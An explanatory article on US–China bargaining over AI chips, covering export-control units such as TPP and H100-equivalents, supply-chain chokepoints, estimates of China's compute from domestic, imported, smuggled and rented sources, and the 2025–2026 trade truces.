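# Truces and arms-control agreements between major powers over AI chips

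## AI chips, computing power and the controls on their trade

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised processors that only a handful of firms can make. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and the two governments have bargained over those restrictions in their trade talks since 2025. Some researchers want states to go further and limit the chips by treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union once limited missiles. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, most of which rest on control of the hardware. "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and by extension the chips that supply it. A compute truce is any arrangement in which rival powers accept reciprocal limits, or a mutual freeze, on AI chips, their trade or their use. No such arrangement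 exists as of early December 2026.

### What the chips do

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with the user's input. Nearly all of the computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. An AI chip is a processor built to do thousands of these operations at once. The best known is Nvidia's H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024 but is now some way behind the newest chips.

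To train a model, a developer feeds it examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts its weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, computes an answer without changing the weights. The same hardware can do both, and Nvidia advertises the H100 for both uses. An inspector who finds a crate of H100s therefore cannot tell from the chips whether their owner means to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

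A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a training run measures how much computation it used. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip or data centre performs each second. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion a second on the short, 8-bit numbers that AI developers now commonly use. If 10,000 H100s ran for ninety days at 40 per cent of that peak, they would complete roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take a single H100 almost 2,500 years at the same rate.

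Large training runs need thousands of chips working as one machine. The chips must exchange results continually as the weights change, and a slow connection leaves fast processors idle. Nvidia's link between H100s carries 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as the chip's standard connection. Memory is also a constraint, because an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. Just storing a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes thirteen of them.

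Each H100 chip also draws up to 700 watts of electricity. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. At that ratio, 10,000 H100s need about 14 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 megawatts for the same number of chips. Almost all of this power becomes heat, which the operator must remove with large cooling equipment, so a big site is hard to hide.

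### Units for counting compute

Any limit needs a unit that both sides can calculate. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines. (The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.) The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

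MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of combined multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

Nvidia's specification for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk to show that the figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in suitably prepared data. The US rule counts only ordinary, "dense" calculation. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's guide to the chip, explains that the values halve without sparsity. That leaves 1,979 trillion operations a second, which already includes the factor of 2. Multiplying by 8 bits gives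 a TPP of about 15,800. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the H100 then performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

Regulators also add up TPP across many chips. A BIS rule of November 2026 on remote access to data centres sets its threshold at 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the combined TPP of about 760 H100s.

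Researchers more often measure computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

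Both units are calculated from chip specifications. Epoch AI calls its own unit an imperfect proxy because actual performance can fall well short of the specified figure. Neither unit accounts for memory or networking. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could differ considerably in what they could train, and a country under a cap could keep increasing its capability by improving whatever the unit leaves out.

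### The supply chain and its control points

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. They mostly outsource manufacturing. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, including Nvidia's H100. Its main Chinese counterpart, SMIC, makes Ascend chips for Huawei on less advanced production lines.

The factories depend in turn on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. The Dutch government blocks their export to China. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the block should in principle prevent China from producing chips at the two- and three-nanometre generations. SMIC can still make older generations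 of chips with older machines, but with lower yield and efficiency.

A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Three firms produce it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The last step is advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base. TSMC's version, CoWoS, dominates, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative at comparable scale or yield.

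Lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging are each concentrated at so few sites that a government or an inspectorate could use them as control points to count new chips or stop their flow. Design is a weaker control point, because a new designer needs skilled engineers and software but no irreplaceable machine. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, because so few plants are involved, the parties to an agreement could track every new AI chip, or halt production altogether if tracking failed. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible at present because such a plant is too large and complex. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* works out from chip sales how much memory, packaging and silicon wafer the chips must have used, and an inspector could use the same method to check a government's declared output.

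They acknowledge that their case covers only technical feasibility and leaves aside law, commerce and sovereignty. Sovereignty matters a great deal here because the narrowest points in the supply chain all lie in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security. This suits a blockade but makes a reciprocal agreement awkward, because China would have to accept monitoring of a chain that its rival already dominates. China would also have to open SMIC's plants, which the Dutch and Taiwanese control points do not cover.

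China's own leverage lies further up the supply chain. It produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in radar, radio and power electronics. It also refines about nine-tenths of the rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and, in small amounts, in much chipmaking equipment. Beijing began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and for several rare earths in April 2025. China can withhold these materials from carmakers and arms manufacturers as well as from the chip industry. This leverage is probably less durable than ASML's, because other countries have the ores and know the chemistry. They mostly lack the plants, which take years to build and struggle to compete on price.

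### The US controls, 2022–2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, equipment for making advanced chips, and a wider range of goods bound for supercomputers in China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) gives the official reasons as China's military modernisation and its policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and military technology. The controls also applied to some chips made abroad with American technology, so foreign factories could not simply take over the orders.

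Industry complained that it had no time to prepare. BIS replied a year later that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile supercomputer parts. Negotiators of a freeze would face the same problem, because a cap announced months ahead gives each side an incentive to keep buying and building until it takes effect.

In October 2023 BIS removed connection speed from its test for chips. The 2022 test had covered only processors that combined high performance with a fast connection to other chips, and Nvidia had responded by selling China models with a slower connection. The new test covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's. It also covered those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a "performance density" of at least 5.92, meaning TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without the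 density test, buyers could have replaced the banned large chips with a greater number of small, efficient ones. BIS would by default refuse licences for sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered there that bought through third countries.

In the public comments, a member of Congress relayed a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by lost American sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that it shared the concern about controls that the United States imposes alone, and that it meant to keep them as focused as possible. BIS thereby conceded the main weakness of a unilateral control, which is that it gives the target country a strong reason to build a substitute. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which a Chinese substitute would need, to the control list.

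The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer than any earlier measure to rationing compute worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote it to regulate the spread of large chip clusters and the weights of the most advanced models. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how it worked. Close allies could buy almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, remained shut out. Each country in the large middle group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents over 2025–2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. The biggest American cloud companies could place at most a quarter of their AI chips in the middle group, and at most 7 per cent of their computing power in any one of its countries.

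Small buyers were exempt from the licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Carnegie pointed out that a company could set up several shell organisations and claim the allowance for each.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Most of the rule's provisions formally remained in place until the November 2026 rule repealed them. The episode shows that officials can write national quotas in a countable unit, but the quotas were never enforced, so it is unknown whether they would have held against shell companies and smugglers.

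### Four kinds of arrangement

Discussion of chips and diplomacy tends to run together four things that bind different parties to different promises.

A unilateral export control is one government's rule about what may leave its territory or, in the American case, what foreigners may sell if they made it with American technology. The target country has promised nothing in return, and the government that wrote the rule can change it at any time. In January 2026, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. US controls on AI chips remain in force as revised.

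In a trade truce, two governments suspend measures against each other for a fixed period. The United States and China agreed to one in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The month before, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. As a result of the truce, BIS suspended that extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A truce of this kind governs what each side will sell and for how long. It does not limit how many chips either side may own or make, and if it frees exports, it adds to the buyer's stock.

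Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that make misunderstanding less likely without limiting anyone's capabilities. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 is the standard example. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, classifies both as confidence-building measures because they don't restrain either country's AI development and have no verification or enforcement. States can easily drop such measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces that it had agreed to provide under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

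An arms-control agreement goes further, because each party accepts a limit on its own capabilities in return for limits on the others, and usually each gets some means of checking compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten divide such an agreement into rules, an institution to settle disputes and penalise violations, and technical mechanisms to verify compliance. A compute truce with reciprocal limits would count as an arms-control agreement. No major powers, including the United States and China, have signed one.

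The same *War on the Rocks* analysis doubts that they soon will. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and there was little interest in a successor. AI has both civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and governments unwilling to disclose what they have. Because nobody yet knows how large the military advantage from AI will be, a government that accepts a limit cannot tell what it is giving up. How much that uncertainty matters to a government will depend partly on whether it believes it is ahead.

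## How much computing power each side has, and what it is worth

### Who owns the chips

Any freeze would start from the stocks each side already holds. Epoch AI produces the main public estimates of those stocks, which Koopmanschap and Barten drew on in July 2026. The estimated world total is 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to named companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China, which left 3.36 million with smaller companies and unknown owners.

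Koopmanschap and Barten write of chips, but Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the 20.2 million must be in the same unit. The figures are for the end of 2025 and replace the total of more than 15 million that Epoch AI published in January 2026.

The unit used to measure computing power matters most for China, whose companies have bought many slow chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that they have bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a model slowed down to comply with US rules. Together, those chips have the computing power of only 224,000 H100s. An inspector who counted chips would therefore credit China with a much larger share of computing power than one who measured operations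 per second.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 per cent, and each owned more than all Chinese companies combined.

A newer figure for China is about twice as high. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. This estimate relies on customs records and domestic production data, so it tracks where the chips went rather than who owns them. The ownership count omits smuggled chips and, according to Epoch AI's methodology, includes no Chinese manufacturer except Huawei. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling (660,000) and ChinaTalk's estimate for the smaller Chinese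 manufacturers (about 200,000) raises China's count from 1.12 million to almost 2 million, or nearly 10 per cent of the total. The two figures therefore seem compatible, though they cover somewhat different periods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China 15 per cent and the United States 75 per cent, but these were shares of the performance in a dataset of AI supercomputers, not of all chips sold.

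The gap between the largest sites is even wider. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 170 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas a data centre full of actual H100s needs about 1.4, including cooling. Other Chinese sites may prove larger. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* describes a campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. The campus opened in August 2026, but it is unclear how much of the planned capacity its owner has built and filled with chips.

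China reports its computing power in exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second). 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper's report from a computing conference in Hunan, gives 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, spread over sites that include 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. That total equals about 2.6 million H100s if the operations are 16-bit, or 1.3 million if they are 8-bit. An agreement that relied on national declarations would first have to settle which kind of operation to count.

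### China's four sources of compute

Chinese companies use Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk estimated each stream in April 2026, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, has forecast the position at the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the institute's totals as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that overseas rental makes up nearly a third of the forecast total and smuggling 7 per cent. SANA's *الصين تلجأ إلى استئجار رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للالتفاف على القيود الأمريكية* puts Chinese production at 1.7 million by the end of 2026, with another 1.3 million in 2027. The figure for legal imports is the least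 certain because it is calculated by subtracting the other streams from the total.

| Source (in H100-equivalents) | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Range | Institute for Progress, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | about 3.0 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | about 2.4 million |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | about 0.6 million |
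| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 2.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 8.8 million |

ChinaTalk also worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and again arrived at 2.8 million. This second estimate gives the first only limited support, because it depends heavily on the assumption that 20 per cent of China's installed chips are working at any moment. Each percentage point of error in that assumption changes the result by about 186,000.

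The home-made stream includes chips with foreign-made parts. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000, and a teardown of its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies had illicitly made millions of chips at TSMC. China could produce much less if its foreign suppliers were fully cut off.

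Legal imports depend on decisions in both capitals. In January 2026 Washington allowed exports to China of Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from IAPS, another Washington think tank, puts the maximum at 890,000 chips and calculates that they would raise China's processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of ChinaTalk's total, so the two estimates cannot cover the same stock. The same shipment would add about a third to ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million. Few of the chips arrived at first. According to AI Central, Beijing told customs officers to block them, and the US commerce secretary confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Beijing later let a small number of companies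 buy limited quantities.

Smuggled chips are the least well documented. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in H100-equivalents in two ways. The first starts at the export end, where indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false, then scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, though it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The result is about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each and gives about 700,000. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 through 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

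ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is lower mostly because it makes different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. The two estimates of the number of chips are fairly close, at 378,000 and 466,000, but Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. A single indictment, over servers made by the American firm Supermicro, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Trade statistics offer some independent support for smuggling on this scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

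Of the sources of China's compute, rental has the widest range of published shares. ChinaTalk put it at more than a third of the total in April 2026 and at two-fifths in mid-November. Days later, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cut that to about a fifth. The Institute for Progress now puts it at 23 per cent. The shares differ mainly because estimates of China's total compute differ, while nearly everyone puts the rented amount at 1.0 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's April estimate used a total of 2.8 million, the Institute for Progress uses 4.6 million, and ChinaTalk's new share implies nearly 6 million. ChinaTalk still estimates that a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, which has to sit in large clusters, is rented.

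The pool could be larger than any of these estimates. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available for anyone to rent, and cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers. Three sites around Johor in Malaysia hold about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. In its April article, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could train large models at such a distance. But Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, relays a Financial Times report that both companies were already doing so in Singapore and Malaysia. Since November 2026 a US rule has required licences for most of this business.

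Two forecasts of China's reliance on foreign chips differ because they cover different things. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, projects that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 per cent of the domestic AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34 to 21 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The Institute for Progress expects about 65 per cent of China's compute to come from American-designed chips in 2027. TrendForce's figure covers one year's sales inside China, while the Institute's covers all the compute Chinese companies can use, including chips bought in earlier years and chips in Johor. Chinese buyers can switch to domestic suppliers at home while their most demanding work continues on Nvidia's chips abroad.

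### From chips to capability

The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. According to Epoch AI's index of model capability, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, but the best Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The Institute for Progress puts the current gap at about six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training.

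The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At that pace, a 16-fold advantage would amount to a lead of nearly two years. The Institute for Progress's own estimate, reported in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), is about thirteen months, presumably because training methods also improve and spread. The institute attributes the difference between that estimate and the observed lead of six and a half months to distillation.

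Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The developer avoids much of the costly trial and error that produced those answers. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have disrupted such efforts and link some to Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes in the model's design.

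The institute seems to have estimated that distillation recovers half the lead by subtracting the observed gap from the predicted one. If so, the estimate also includes anything else that helps Chinese developers, such as good engineering and uncounted compute. The 16 to 1 ratio is also open to doubt. Epoch AI's shares by location give a ratio of about 7 to 1 for all AI compute. If that ratio held for training too, the same reasoning would predict a lead of only about nine months, leaving a much smaller difference to attribute to distillation.

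Chinese engineering is good. DeepSeek said it spent $6 million training the model that shook American technology shares in January 2025, at a time when American companies were spending tens of millions. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* adds that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. A lead of that size means users prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The lead is often cited as 2.7 per cent, but that figure means little because Arena scores have no natural zero. Everyday questions may also not show what the strongest models can do. A joint assessment by the American and British governments found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models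 at cyber tasks.

The best evidence that frontier AI still needs compute is what Chinese developers do when they lack it. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with Huawei's engineers on site, could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next flagship model, due in November 2026, has been delayed and may not appear until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations expected its major releases, now about six months apart, to come more than a year apart if it lost all overseas compute. These are anonymous accounts from the first weeks of the new rule, and companies that want the rule softened have reason to stress the damage. Anthropic also holds that Chinese developers are behind because they lack compute, but it competes with them.

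Some of the gap in chips would remain even if every export control disappeared, because Chinese developers also have less money to spend. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that both export controls and limited capital constrain them. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

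Chan told Lin that distillation and compute matter at different stages. Pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, takes very large clusters and so depends on rented chips. Training on another model's answers helps most in post-training, which refines those abilities. Distillation can therefore speed up releases between flagship models, but it does less to replace the large training run that starts each new generation. A developer that relies on distillation can follow closely but needs another method to lead, because someone else must first build the stronger model.

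Whether following closely is good enough depends on what a government wants AI for. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China can gain an advantage without having the most advanced models. Open models, which anyone can download, need less compute to put to use, and factories that adopt them generate data that foreign competitors cannot buy. If so, even successful limits on training would leave China's industrial advantage intact. But running models for a whole economy also takes a great deal of compute, so using less for each task only delays the shortage.

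### How quickly Chinese production could erode the lead

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, with the power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would then be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of American capacity. That comparison also counts chips from Google and the other American designers.

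High-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's production more than the processor does. Chinese firms stockpiled over 10 million foreign memory stacks before the US restricted such memory in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million Huawei chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory, so they are suited to reading a user's input but poor at generating long answers. Huawei's output could therefore fall before it recovers.

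The recovery depends largely on CXMT, China's biggest memory maker. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will increase the silicon wafers it devotes to this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei could then make chips with the combined computing power of about 1 million H100s a year. Nvidia's output would by then be approaching the equivalent of 100 million, so Huawei's would still be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese plants supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

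After 2028 the processors become the tighter constraint. AI Central reports that SMIC plans to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips in 2026. Without EUV machines, however, SMIC is likely to stay at the equivalent of 5 nanometres or worse until at least 2030, and TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. Huawei intends to compensate by putting more silicon in each package, linking thousands of chips into one system and, from 2030, stacking layers of logic. It has also brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by nine months, to early 2027. Nvidia is using most of the same techniques from a better starting point, and expects to ship stacked chips in 2028.

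In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, China's memory industry expands far beyond current forecasts and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028. The research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur have a lower forecast. They expect the whole country to have 10,524 exaflops by 2030, or about 10.6 million H100-equivalents if they count 16-bit operations. Their forecast implies growth of about 50 per cent a year, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows the computing power of new chips sold worldwide growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, China's share of the world's compute would shrink.

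All these projections assume that the controls hold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in one year would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A US decision to allow those sales could thus matter more than several years of work at SMIC and CXMT.

The American lead in total compute therefore looks secure until at least 2030, but the leverage from withholding chips could weaken sooner. A million H100-equivalents a year is a trivial share of world output in 2028, but it is enough to equip a hundred clusters of 10,000 H100s, each big enough for a large training run. By then China could do a good deal of advanced training without American chips, and Washington would have less to offer in exchange for a limit on that training.

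## What happened when chips entered US–China bargaining, 2025–2026

The United States has used its lead in chips as leverage with China since the spring of 2025. The known exchanges concern minerals, tariffs and purchases of American goods, and none limits how many chips China may own or what it may train on them. They are still the closest thing to a record of the two governments bargaining over compute.

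### The H20, April to October 2025

President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods steeply in early April 2025, and on 4 April China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Days later the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped the sales. The H20 calculates far more slowly than the H100 but has more memory and a faster connection to it, so it runs trained models better than its TPP suggests. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

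The two governments paused their highest tariffs in Geneva in May and settled a dispute over rare-earth shipments in London in June. In July the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences to sell the H20 chip in China after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had included the chip in its deal for rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American negotiators had used it as leverage in both cities. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China. Critics objected that this put a price on a control meant to protect national security, and lawyers pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

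Beijing showed little interest in the chips it had regained access to. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, hidden functions that would let someone track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied there were any. The suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had introduced a bill in May to require location checks in exported AI chips. Chinese officials discouraged companies from ordering the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the three months to late October. Washington's 15 per cent share of that would have been $7.5 million.

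### The Affiliates Rule, the rare-earth rules and Busan

The next round began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, could keep buying American technology through a legally separate subsidiary that BIS had not listed by name. The new rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed firms own half or more. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), two listed companies hold 30 and 20 per cent of a third, so the rule applies because their combined stake is 50 per cent. The restrictions also pass down through chains of subsidiaries. Control alone does not trigger them automatically, so a company could escape them even if a listed firm held 40 per cent of it and most of its board seats. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026),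 an exporter who knows that a listed firm owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

China answered on 9 October with four sets of controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, they covered additional rare earths, the equipment and know-how for processing them, and foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths or depend on Chinese technology. They put particular restrictions on military, semiconductor and AI uses. A company in Europe could need Beijing's permission to sell to a company in America. Washington had claimed the same kind of authority over foreign-made chips since 2022. Trump responded to China's controls by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff from 1 November.

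Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan on 30 October and agreed to suspend most of these measures for a year. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and halved a 20 per cent tariff that Trump had imposed over fentanyl, cutting the average US tariff on Chinese goods from about 57 to 47 per cent. China suspended the 9 October rules and, until 27 November 2026, a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in December 2024 in retaliation for US chip controls. It removed 15 American companies from its export blacklist and suspended the listing of another 16. It also dropped its retaliatory tariffs on many American farm products but kept a 10 per cent tariff on all American goods.

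In the main exchange, each side gave up a restriction that was about a month old. Older controls stayed in place, including the US limits on advanced chips. Trump said in an interview soon afterwards that the United States would "not let anybody have" the most advanced ones. Even so, Morrison Foerster points out that two presidents settling the timetable of a BIS rule in trade talks was a change from past practice, particularly because the rule was not specific to China.

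The governments published no joint text. Their separate accounts mostly agree, but they differ on how far China would relax its mineral controls, which mattered a great deal to American manufacturers. According to the White House, China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite that would in practice remove its controls. The Chinese account contains no such promise and mentions only the October rules, so it was unclear whether American buyers still needed licences under the rules of April 2025.

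### The H200, December 2025 to October 2026

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, provided the US government received 25 per cent. The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20. Trump said Xi had responded positively, but China announced no concession in return.

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026, when it began to review such sales case by case. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200, at about 15,800, but not the newer B200. Under the text in the Federal Register, Chinese orders must not delay deliveries to American customers or take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a more advanced generation. The buyer in China must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half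 the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

That last condition is in effect a quota that rises and falls with American demand. The IAPS maximum of 890,000 H200s for China would correspond to about 1.8 million sold in the United States. A chip that Nvidia designed only for China, like the H20, would have no American sales and so a quota of zero.

An independent laboratory in the United States must also test each shipment before it goes to China, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. This testing requirement helps with the legal difficulty over the 15 per cent deal. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they have to enter the United States for testing, and the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff.

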